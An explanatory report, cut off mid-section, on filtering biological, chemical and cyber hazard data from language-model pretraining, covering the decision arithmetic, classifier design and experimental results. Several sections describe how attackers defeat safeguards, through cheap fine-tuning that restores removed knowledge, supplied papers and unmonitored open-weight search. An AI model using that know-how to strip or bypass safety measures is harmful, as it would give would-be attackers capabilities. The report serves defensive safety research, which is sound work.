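# Filtering Hazardous Data from Large AI Training Runs: By Default or Only When a Forecast Calls for It

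## What has to be decided before training begins

Data filtering is a safety measure that developers can apply before training a large language model. The developer searches the training text for hazardous data, which is material that would help someone cause mass harm by biological, chemical or cyber means, and removes or masks it. The aim is a model that never learns this material, rather than one that learns it and usually declines to share it.

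A developer collects the training text, freezes it, and then starts a run that is too expensive to repeat casually. Filtering has to happen before the freeze, when there is no finished model to test. But the choice whether to filter depends on how capable that model will be. The developer knows how large the planned run is, how earlier models scored and roughly what a filter would cost, but has to forecast the new model's capabilities.

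### Why the choice comes so early

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text called the pretraining corpus. With each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. Even research models of modest size train on a lot of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In later, shorter stages, the developer turns the predictor into an assistant and teaches it to refuse certain requests.

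Developers don't choose each fact a model learns in pretraining. A model that predicts virology papers well has learned a lot of virology, and some of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate work and attacks. The techniques for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence help vaccine researchers and would also help someone who wanted to make a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled bad actors can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. Developers who filter training data face the same ambiguity earlier, in documents instead of queries.

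Developers have to make the filtering decision before training because, if tests later find dangerous knowledge in the model, the effects of existing methods for deleting it do not last. O'Brien and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on open models, report that an attacker can consistently undo these methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of text), and sometimes fewer. They quote an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It tends to add a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more fine-tuning on a related task brings the hidden capability back.

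Adding knowledge a model never learned is harder than recovering knowledge suppressed after training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites newer work, including a 2026 paper by Rathi and Radford, in which undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. The same study describes an alternative to filtering in which the developer confines dual-use knowledge to a small subset of the parameters during training and removes those parameters before release. This yields one model with the capability for trusted users and one without it. This method must also be in place when training starts.

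### What counts as dangerous

A filter is worth having only if the model would otherwise be dangerous, and developers have tried to define "dangerous" in advance. They do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the published frameworks of the industry body's members, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds that their biological thresholds are slight variations on one test, which is whether the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources open to them.

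Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, a model reaches the threshold, called CB-1, when it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches a higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, when it can stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

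For the lower threshold, Anthropic's plan includes classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, access controls for trusted users, a continuing search for ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights. These measures all protect a finished model, and none of them filters the training data, so a developer can meet such a plan in full and still have to decide whether to filter.

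Even after a model is trained, it is hard to tell whether it has crossed a threshold of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that "significant" has no agreed definition and leaves developers to use their judgment. Developers also use different baselines. In the frameworks of May 2025, Anthropic compared a model's help with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models in September, reports mixed results for Mythos 5.1. The model scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, where the experts who took it averaged 0.221. Another test required it to design DNA fragments that would evade screening by gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus, and it met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to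 say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and conservatively treated this one as if it had.

A forecaster has to make the same judgment with less evidence. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, but the corpus is already in use by the time the first snapshot exists. The only relevant quantity a developer knows exactly before training is the computing power it plans to use. The Frontier Model Forum describes computing power as an easily measured but imperfect proxy for capability, since more of it does not always mean more risk.

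### Three policies and four outcomes

A developer can adopt one of three standing policies.

Default filtering is the precautionary policy, under which the developer filters every large run regardless of the forecast. It has precedent among models built specifically for biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* calls filtering the safeguard of choice for them. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes humans, other animals and plants) out of the training data. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

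With forecast-triggered filtering, the developer estimates for each training run how likely the unfiltered model is to cross a threshold, and filters only if that probability is high enough.

The third policy is to filter nothing and rely entirely on deployment safeguards, the protections around a finished model such as refusal training, request screening and limits on access. The case for it is both commercial and scientific. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for the version with looser safeguards. A filter that removed biology from the training data would remove that knowledge from their version too.

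An outsider often cannot tell which policy a company follows. In its account of the training data for the 5.1 models, Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its "data cleaning and filtering methods" but names no hazardous subject as a target, so it could be following any of the three policies.

Filtering by default resembles a precaution that companies already take after training. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on its stronger set of safeguards without having determined that the model needed them, and said it might remove or adjust them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. A filtering decision is harder to reverse. Restoring the missing text requires further training, and a developer who skips the filter and later regrets it has to rely on removal methods that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can defeat.

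Whichever policy the developer follows, each run ends in one of four ways.

| | The unfiltered model would cross the threshold | The unfiltered model would stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer filters** | The filter averts some or all of the added harm, at the price of some benign capability | False alarm: the developer gives up benign capability and gains no safety at this threshold |
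| **The developer does not filter** | Miss: the model has the dangerous ability, and only deployment safeguards stand in the way | The developer loses nothing |

A false alarm is a run the developer filters even though the model would have stayed below the threshold without filtering. A miss is an unfiltered run whose model crosses the threshold.

False alarms are harder to notice than misses. A developer that filters has no unfiltered model to test, so to confirm a false alarm it would have to train a second model on the full corpus, and at the scale of a leading model hardly anyone would pay for that. For example, researchers have shown that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the viral genomes excluded from its training data can improve some dual-use capabilities, but according to the protein study, nobody knows how the model would have performed without the filter. A developer can discover a miss by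 testing the model it has. By then, though, it has spent the training budget, and it will be tempted to release the model and rely on deployment safeguards.

Filtering a run is worthwhile when p, the forecast probability that the unfiltered model would cross the threshold, exceeds the critical probability p* = C/(eL). Here C is what the developer gives up by filtering the run, mainly the benign capability removed along with the hazardous text. L is the loss when an unfiltered model crosses the threshold, compared with a model that stays below it. The filter's effectiveness, e, is the share of L that filtering would avert.

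Supporters of default filtering and supporters of forecasts can accept the same arithmetic. They are likely to disagree about whether p* is so low that p exceeds it for practically every large run, and whether anyone can estimate p well enough to identify the exceptions.

### Why the choice is live in 2026

Anthropic already treats its most capable models as having reached the lower biological threshold, CB-1. It put Claude Mythos 5 in that group in June 2026. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A month later it also put Claude Opus 5, which is no more capable overall than Anthropic's best general-access model, in the CB-1 group. Mythos 5.2, released in November, had modestly better biology results, and Anthropic again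 did not find that it reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but doubts that Anthropic's way of testing would detect the step to CB-2 in advance.

For the next model of this class, p at the lower threshold is close to 1. Default and forecast-triggered filtering then both lead to filtering, unless its drawbacks outweigh the most harm it could prevent. At the higher threshold, p is very uncertain, and the two policies can lead to different decisions.

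They can also diverge for the runs that trail the leaders, many of which produce open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Several recent estimates put these runs months behind. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general benchmark scores in early December and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates an overall gap of about four months. The lag is longer on cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

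These figures are informative, though none of them measures biological capability. A model can trail by three months on general tests and by much more in virology, particularly if its developer filtered the corpus. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out the lower threshold. If the lag in biology is similar to the lag elsewhere, the best unfiltered open-weight models have already reached that level, and p for their successors is high too. The uncertain cases are the smaller runs, at companies with less money or in the cheaper tiers of a large company's range. Only some of these models will cross the threshold within a release or two, and a forecast that could identify them would let developers avoid filtering many of the others unnecessarily.

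Failing to forecast a hazard matters more for an open-weight model. A closed model's developer can respond by tightening its classifiers or withdrawing access, but released weights cannot be recalled, and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune away the refusals. Release therefore removes much of the protection in the "no filtering" policy, while the effects of filtering the training data carry over to every copy.

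### The order of the decision

The developer first assesses what the filter removes from the forget domain (the subject it is meant to keep out of the model) and what it damages in the retain domain (everything it is meant to leave intact). Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, so to estimate e the developer has to judge whether the filter would keep a frontier model below the threshold. It then estimates C, the loss from a false alarm, and L, the loss from a miss, followed by the forecast, p. With those four estimates, it can calculate p* and compare it with p. It also has to decide how to act if the forecast is not very reliable, and to work through biology, chemistry and cyber separately, since a filter or forecast that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

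## Building the filter and measuring what it removes

A filter's effectiveness, e, depends on how much of the hazardous data it catches and on how much a model can still work out from the rest of the corpus. Researchers estimate e by training two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, then testing both. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, describes each step for a filter aimed at biological threats.

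### Finding the hazardous data

A developer needs examples of hazardous data before it can search for more. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) project, which produced a public multiple-choice exam on knowledge that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. The project also compiled 24,453 research papers on sensitive biology subjects and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues call the content of the sensitive papers "biothreat proxy knowledge" because it stands in for information that would be dangerous to publish.

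Nearly all of these examples are scientific papers, but a pretraining corpus also contains lecture notes, news and exam questions. To cover more kinds of text, the researchers used one language model to rewrite each sensitive paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and a larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, to label about 75,000 ordinary web documents. After setting some documents aside for testing, they had 198,184 labelled examples.

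The corpus for the main part of pretraining contained about 410 million documents, so the first pass over it had to use little compute. The researchers used a blocklist of technical terms, which can be matched without specialised processors. Llama 3.3 70B extracted candidate terms from the sensitive papers and then checked each one again for relevance to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if sensitive papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58% of the total, stayed in the corpus.

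The list is broad. A published sample of 100 terms includes "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly". A general article about vaccines could easily contain two of the listed terms.

In the second stage, a small model called a classifier scores each document the blocklist flagged, from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning an existing language model, ModernBERT-Large, on their labelled examples. It processes long documents in chunks, and a single high-scoring chunk is enough to remove the whole document.

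Building both stages and running them over the whole corpus took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The filtering run itself lasted about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 processors. About half of the computation went to generating synthetic examples for the classifier, which a developer does only once, whatever the size of the corpus. Filtering's share also shrinks as models grow, because training a larger model on the same text takes more computation, while scanning the text takes the same amount. Computation is therefore a minor part of C, the cost of filtering a run.

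### Setting the cut-off

The developer still has to choose a cut-off, the score above which the filter removes a document. The choice affects both recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision, because the filter also removes more harmless documents.

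The blocklist alone has high recall but poor precision. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on about 30,000 documents, about 10,800 of which contained proxy knowledge. It flagged all but about 190 of those (98% recall), but it also flagged roughly 13,500 harmless documents (44% precision).

Precision is probably lower on the real corpus than on the test set, where a third of the documents are hazardous, because hazardous text is much rarer in the real corpus. The blocklist alone flags 8.42% of pretraining documents. Adding the classifier as a second stage, with a cut-off of 0.5, reduces the share removed to 0.94%. If that cut-off accurately separates hazardous from harmless text, about eight in nine of the documents the blocklist flags are harmless.

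The researchers nevertheless chose a far lower cut-off, 0.0105, for their main two-stage filter. They applied it to annealing, the last stretch of pretraining, in which the model trains on 50 billion tokens richer in science and instructions. The filter removed 4.96% of documents at this stage, compared with 2.02% at a cut-off of 0.5 and 9.36% with the blocklist alone.

They preferred to remove too much because a few missed documents can undo much of a filter's effect. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a 64-million-parameter model and children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove and deliberately left a known share of the Spanish stories in the training data. The filtered model's ability to predict Spanish text recovered quickly when even a few of those stories remained.

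Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar pattern in medical text. They flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, and even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective, though further errors did progressively less damage. They compensated by lowering the cut-off. With a very low cut-off, even a weak classifier removes a larger share of medical text than of other text, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. The model performs worse on everything, however, so a developer with a poor classifier can recover some of e by accepting a higher C.

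Widening the forget domain can also catch more, but it may not make the lost knowledge much harder to restore. Shilov and colleagues also trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. One filter removed articles on biology, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of further training after the stricter filter, about 8% more than the 85 million needed after the narrower one.

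### Replacing text and training a twin

Removing documents leaves a smaller corpus with less science, so a developer who trained on what was left could not tell whether a lower score came from the missing hazardous data or from less training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore filled the gaps with documents that the blocklist flagged but the classifier passed, which kept the share of scientific text similar. They also trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the data, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

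The unfiltered comparison model had the same architecture and the same amount of training. Each run used 128 H100s for about five days, and the computing contract for all the project's pretraining runs was $476,000. A research team can afford to train a comparison model at that price, which is why the evidence on filters comes from models of this size or smaller.

### Biology in 6.9-billion-parameter models

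O'Brien and colleagues built several versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two listed terms, which removes 8.42% of pretraining documents. The weak filter works the same way in the main stage of pretraining but uses both the blocklist and the classifier for annealing.

O'Brien and colleagues had to fix WMDP's biology questions before testing the models on them. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models that saw only the answer options all got the same 405 questions right, so the researchers dropped those and kept 868. They also prepared a "cloze" version of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the researchers check which answer it rates as the most probable continuation.

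The table gives the scores for the unfiltered twin and for four combinations of filters. The general score averages four tests of broad knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in annealing | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, cloze | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist (strong) | Blocklist (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
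| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

On the cloze questions, all four filters lowered the model's accuracy to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored 9 to 12 points above that level. Some of that gap may come from skill at eliminating bad options, which a biology filter should not affect.

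The general scores barely changed. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points and the average by half a point. The gains in the other rows come mostly from one reading test, whose score varied by up to seven points between the models, so a difference of a point or two in the average is weak evidence that a filter helped or hurt.

If the filter had removed many exam questions, the filtered model might also have scored lower on proxy knowledge because it was unfamiliar with such questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered model and a filtered one on 98,764 more multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the biology exam and the gap between them remained, which supports the view that the filtered model lacked the facts.

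A more serious weakness is that the sensitive papers used to train the filter include some that the exam questions were based on. The information a real attacker needs would not match the filter's training examples so closely, and the filter's recall on hazards its builders had not thought of could be much lower than 98%.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the sensitive papers, with 305 million tokens in each run. The researchers adjusted every parameter in two of the runs and only a small set of added ones in the other two. Models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. One such method, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, also failed under harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. O'Brien and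 colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and they expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good training data. Compiling the WMDP datasets and exams cost over $200,000.

Filtering does not prevent a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of sensitive papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract this way, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

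This matters for e because an attacker who can find the right paper can give it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the attacker could also read the paper unaided, so the model adds little. That is persuasive for a model of this size, but less so for one that can explain the paper, notice what it leaves out and plan the laboratory work. A company could also use this property for good by connecting trusted customers to a database of dual-use papers and giving everyone else only the filtered model.

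### Why Anthropic's three-point drop is a 33% cut

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported an experiment at Anthropic covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They compared six ways of detecting harmful documents:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with a written definition of harmful content in its prompt
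- a pair of models, one of them fine-tuned on weapons text, where a document counts as harmful if the fine-tuned one predicts it much better than the ordinary one does
- a similar pair in which the weapons text is in one model's prompt and nobody fine-tunes it
- FastText, a very cheap classifier that works from words and pairs of words
- a list of weapons-related names, where the score is how densely they occur in the document

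The team had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions served as harmless examples, and answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model without refusals served as harmful ones. The team then ranked the classifiers by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the written definition scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

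Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so the team scanned the corpus with the small model and tried the larger one as a second check on the documents it flagged. With that second check, the filter no longer reduced weapons knowledge, and the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which the larger model had scored so well. The developers had to train a model on the filtered data to learn that their best classifier made a poor filter, because its F1 score reflected only its performance on the test documents.

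They chose to use only the small model. They read samples of the documents it flagged and agreed that these were the kind they meant to remove. This checks the filter's precision but not its recall, which would require looking through the documents it left in.

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models of what they call medium size, drawing replacement documents from a larger pool so that both corpora had the same number of examples. At a cut-off of 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a drop of 2.9 points, or about 9% of the original score. The team reports it as a cut of 33%, because it measures only the part of the score that guessing cannot explain. A model that knows nothing gets 25% of four-option questions right. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above that and the filtered one 5.8 points above it, so the share of above-chance performance that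 survived was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

and the filter had removed the other third.

Subtracting chance is reasonable, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors when the starting score is low. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points, and across those margins the reduction ranges from about 25% to 41%. The team found no significant drop on the harmless tests at this cut-off, although the mathematics results were noisy across the range of cut-offs.

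By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' four filters cut their models' above-chance performance by 35% to 50% on multiple-choice questions and by 84% to 100% on cloze questions. The question format affected the apparent strength of filtering more than the choice of filter did. None of these percentages is an estimate of e, the share of harm averted. Removing a third of the facts might avert most of the harm if an attacker needs all of them, or almost none if the missing third is easy to look up.

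The unfiltered model in Anthropic's experiment also scored only 9 points above chance, so it is hard to infer how filtering would affect a model that outscores experts. Chen and colleagues did not study resistance to fine-tuning or the use of hazardous text supplied in a prompt, and left both for future work.

### Masking tokens instead of dropping documents

The filters described so far keep or discard whole documents, so a long article with one hazardous paragraph is either lost entirely or kept with that paragraph included. Rathi and Radford tried filtering individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve, because their models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any truly dangerous ability.

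Labelling individual tokens by hand would be impractical, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. They picked out 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second condition is meant to catch all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". Running this method on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a classifier that needs less compute on those. They then filtered medical tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. With removal, a blank placeholder also replaces each medical token,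 so the model never reads the original.

The researchers compared the methods by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Using models of 521 million parameters, they varied the cut-off so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods worsened the prediction of medical text equally, token filtering worsened the prediction of biology text less than document filtering did.

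The difference grew with scale. Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a slowdown, which is how many times more computation a filtered model takes than an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal.

These multipliers are easier to judge as model sizes. When developers scale a model and its training data together, as Rathi and Radford did, the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Document filtering therefore left a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicting medical text about as well as one with 330 million trained on unfiltered data. Token removal left it at the level of one with about 20 million. The smallest model in their series has 61 million parameters, so 7,000 is best taken as an order of magnitude.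 Expressing the effect as a slowdown also makes it look larger, because each improvement in prediction takes much more computation than the one before, and a moderate gap in loss becomes an enormous multiple.

Exam results show the same pattern, though less dramatically. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect other subjects. When the models wrote free-form answers to consumer health questions, Claude Sonnet 4 graded the token-filtered models' answers as roughly ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a milder effect. Free-form answers are a better test than multiple choice because they leave no options to eliminate, but few developers would release a model that responds to questions about conditions such as bone cysts with confident nonsense.

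Rathi and Radford also checked whether they could teach the filtered models to decline medical questions. After token removal, the model refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered ordinary requests. After document filtering, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer that relies on both a filter and refusal training would need to know this before choosing a filtering method, because token removal appears to help refusal training and document filtering appears to hinder it.

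Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison in *DETER*, training models of up to about one billion parameters on similar data, again with medicine as the forget domain. They dropped the documents holding the most medical 20% of tokens from one corpus and filtered 15% to 20% of individual tokens from another. At the largest model size, token filtering raised the loss on both medical exam questions and biology questions more than twice as much as document filtering did. With either method, the loss rose about a third as much on biology questions as on medical ones.

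At these settings, token filtering had a stronger effect than document filtering but was not more selective. Glarou and Jaggi used only one setting for each model size, so this does not refute Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods over a range of cut-offs. But a developer should not assume that token filtering will give the better trade-off at the cut-off it chooses. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, 0.10 million tokens of medical text were enough to return the document-filtered model's loss to the unfiltered level, and 0.23 million were enough for the token-filtered model. *Deep Ignorance* used far more, 305 million tokens, but it measured exam performance on biothreat knowledge rather than loss.

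### Closer stand-ins for the hazard

Medicine is a convenient proxy because even a small model picks up some of it. It is also a huge subject with a distinctive vocabulary, which makes it easier to find than the few thousand documents that might matter to someone building a weapon. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on subjects nearer to the real concern, using papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, plus code in the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for specialised software. Filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on the removed subjects and stayed close on the rest. The gap on the removed subjects widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The data came already sorted by subject, so the experiment shows what a filter achieves when the labels are good, but not how well a filter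 could find the virology in a web corpus.

They also measured how well a model predicts text, and predicting virology papers is different from doing virology. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, came closer to testing a skill. They filtered documents about the programming language Rust down to 3% of their usual share and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result. When they asked it to write Rust functions, 18% of its attempts still compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Compiling is a low bar, but it tests code the model wrote rather than its choice among four options.

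Filtering seems to work better on factual knowledge than on behaviours. Other teams have filtered toxic text from pretraining, and some of their models were easier to manipulate into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or comply with a bad request, whereas the details of a laboratory method appear in only a few documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering also appears more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Weapons work needs the kind of knowledge a filter can remove, but it also needs planning, troubleshooting and the ability to read a paper and apply it, which a model learns from the whole corpus.

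## Judging whether the filter would keep a frontier model below the threshold

Without an otherwise identical unfiltered model to compare against, a company planning a frontier run has to estimate e, the share of L that filtering would avert, from experiments on much smaller models and the little that developers have disclosed about large ones.

The estimate of e depends mainly on whether the filtered model ends up below the capability threshold. Suppose the unfiltered model would land just above it. If filtering brings the model below the threshold and nobody can restore the missing knowledge, e is close to 1. If the filtered model is worse at virology but still above the threshold, e is close to 0, even if its exam scores fell a lot.

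A filter can fail to keep a model below the threshold even when it catches nearly all the hazardous text. The model may infer the missing facts from general science or look them up with a search tool, and anyone who has its weights can train it on the removed material.

### Inferring the missing facts

The clearest measurement of inference comes from protein models. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere trained models to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, which also teaches them to predict how a mutation will change what a protein does. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

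Each model was scored by the rank correlation between its mutation predictions and laboratory measurements, which is 1 when the two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, both gained about 0.23. The filter was therefore selective, but the filtered models still improved on viruses by training on other proteins. The 36% figure has a wide margin of error, from 13% to 60%, partly because there were only 31 viral datasets to test against.

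At the two largest sizes, the filter damaged predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of stability, which is whether a protein keeps its shape. This may be because stability follows physical rules that all proteins share, which a model can learn without training on viruses. Most of the damage was to predictions for retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best, while two other virus families showed almost no loss. A developer worried about a pathogen from a family the filter barely affected therefore can't rely on the average loss.

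Language models probably follow the same pattern, keeping general laboratory competence and losing details specific to one pathogen. The Rust experiment suggests this, since a model trained on 3% of the usual Rust documents still wrote some functions that compiled. Language models can also reason through a problem step by step, which the protein models cannot do. People used experiments to work out every existing weapon, which weakens the argument by some critics of filtering that a capable enough model could do it again. A model that can only reason has to guess which of several plausible procedures works in practice, and it is at a disadvantage where the corpus contained no examples.

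### Looking the facts up

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well once the researchers put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Frontier models can now search the web themselves, so the user doesn't have to find the abstract.

Critics have turned this into a general argument against filtering. Even if a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge, left everything else intact and could not be undone by fine-tuning, a model with a search tool could still read the papers that contain it. To prevent that, the developer would have to monitor what the model retrieves and writes, and a developer with good enough monitoring does not seem to need the filter.

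Real monitors catch some attempts and miss others, but the argument assumes that monitoring either works or doesn't. When the monitor misses an attempt, a model that has to look everything up gives the attacker less help, because some of the material is hard to find and a model without the background may not search when it needs to. The developer of a closed model can also screen the model's searches, whereas nothing recalled from the weights is visible until the model writes its answer.

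This defence is weaker for an open-weight model. The user runs it on their own computer, chooses its search tools and can load a private library of papers, and no company monitors the searches.

### Restoring the knowledge by further training

Anyone with the weights can also train the model further. In the protein study, fine-tuning on the removed viral families restored almost all the lost performance at every model size. Recovery cost more for larger models, but even at 3 billion parameters it took at most 20 hours on one H100 processor, which cost about $80. The same researchers estimated that one of the 10,000-step fine-tuning attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50 in computing.

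Recovery would cost more for a frontier model. Between the two largest protein models, the cost grew roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, recovery would cost about $80,000 for a model a thousand times larger, which would deter most individuals but not a well-funded group. This is a loose extrapolation, because the researchers trained all their models on the same amount of data, while frontier developers train larger models on more data.

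The other obstacles are data and skill. The $50 figure is for an attacker who already has a suitable dataset. The missing protein sequences are in public databases, but nobody publishes a ready-made course in weapons work. But only one person has to succeed, because whoever restores the knowledge can upload the altered model for people with no machine-learning skill to download.

Scale AI, a data company, worked with Princeton University, the Center for AI Safety and others on BioRiskEval, a set of tests for open biological models such as Evo 2. They found that harmful knowledge may persist in the internal layers of models trained on filtered data, and that common techniques can recover it.

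Glarou and Jaggi have tried to make the effects of filtering last longer with a method called DETER. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step on removed medical text that makes it worse at predicting that text. They wanted to know whether suppressing a subject throughout pretraining would be harder to undo than filtering alone, or than suppressing it once the model is finished.

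With DETER, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make a model of about one billion parameters predict as well as the unfiltered one, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. For the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the ratio was only 3, so the protection grew with size. A common method for removing knowledge after pretraining, given the same amount of medical text, raised the requirement by about half. DETER made the largest model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did, but left its general performance almost unchanged.

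The protection is still weak in absolute terms. The largest model trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, so 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of its pretraining. That figure is also based only on how well the model predicts medical papers. On medical exam questions, the DETER model still scored below the filtered one when the researchers extended the attack to 0.08% of pretraining. That is encouraging, but no one has tried the method on a model near a real capability threshold.

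### Claude Opus 4

The best-documented frontier model near the lower biological threshold is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model and its research tools, with the model's safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

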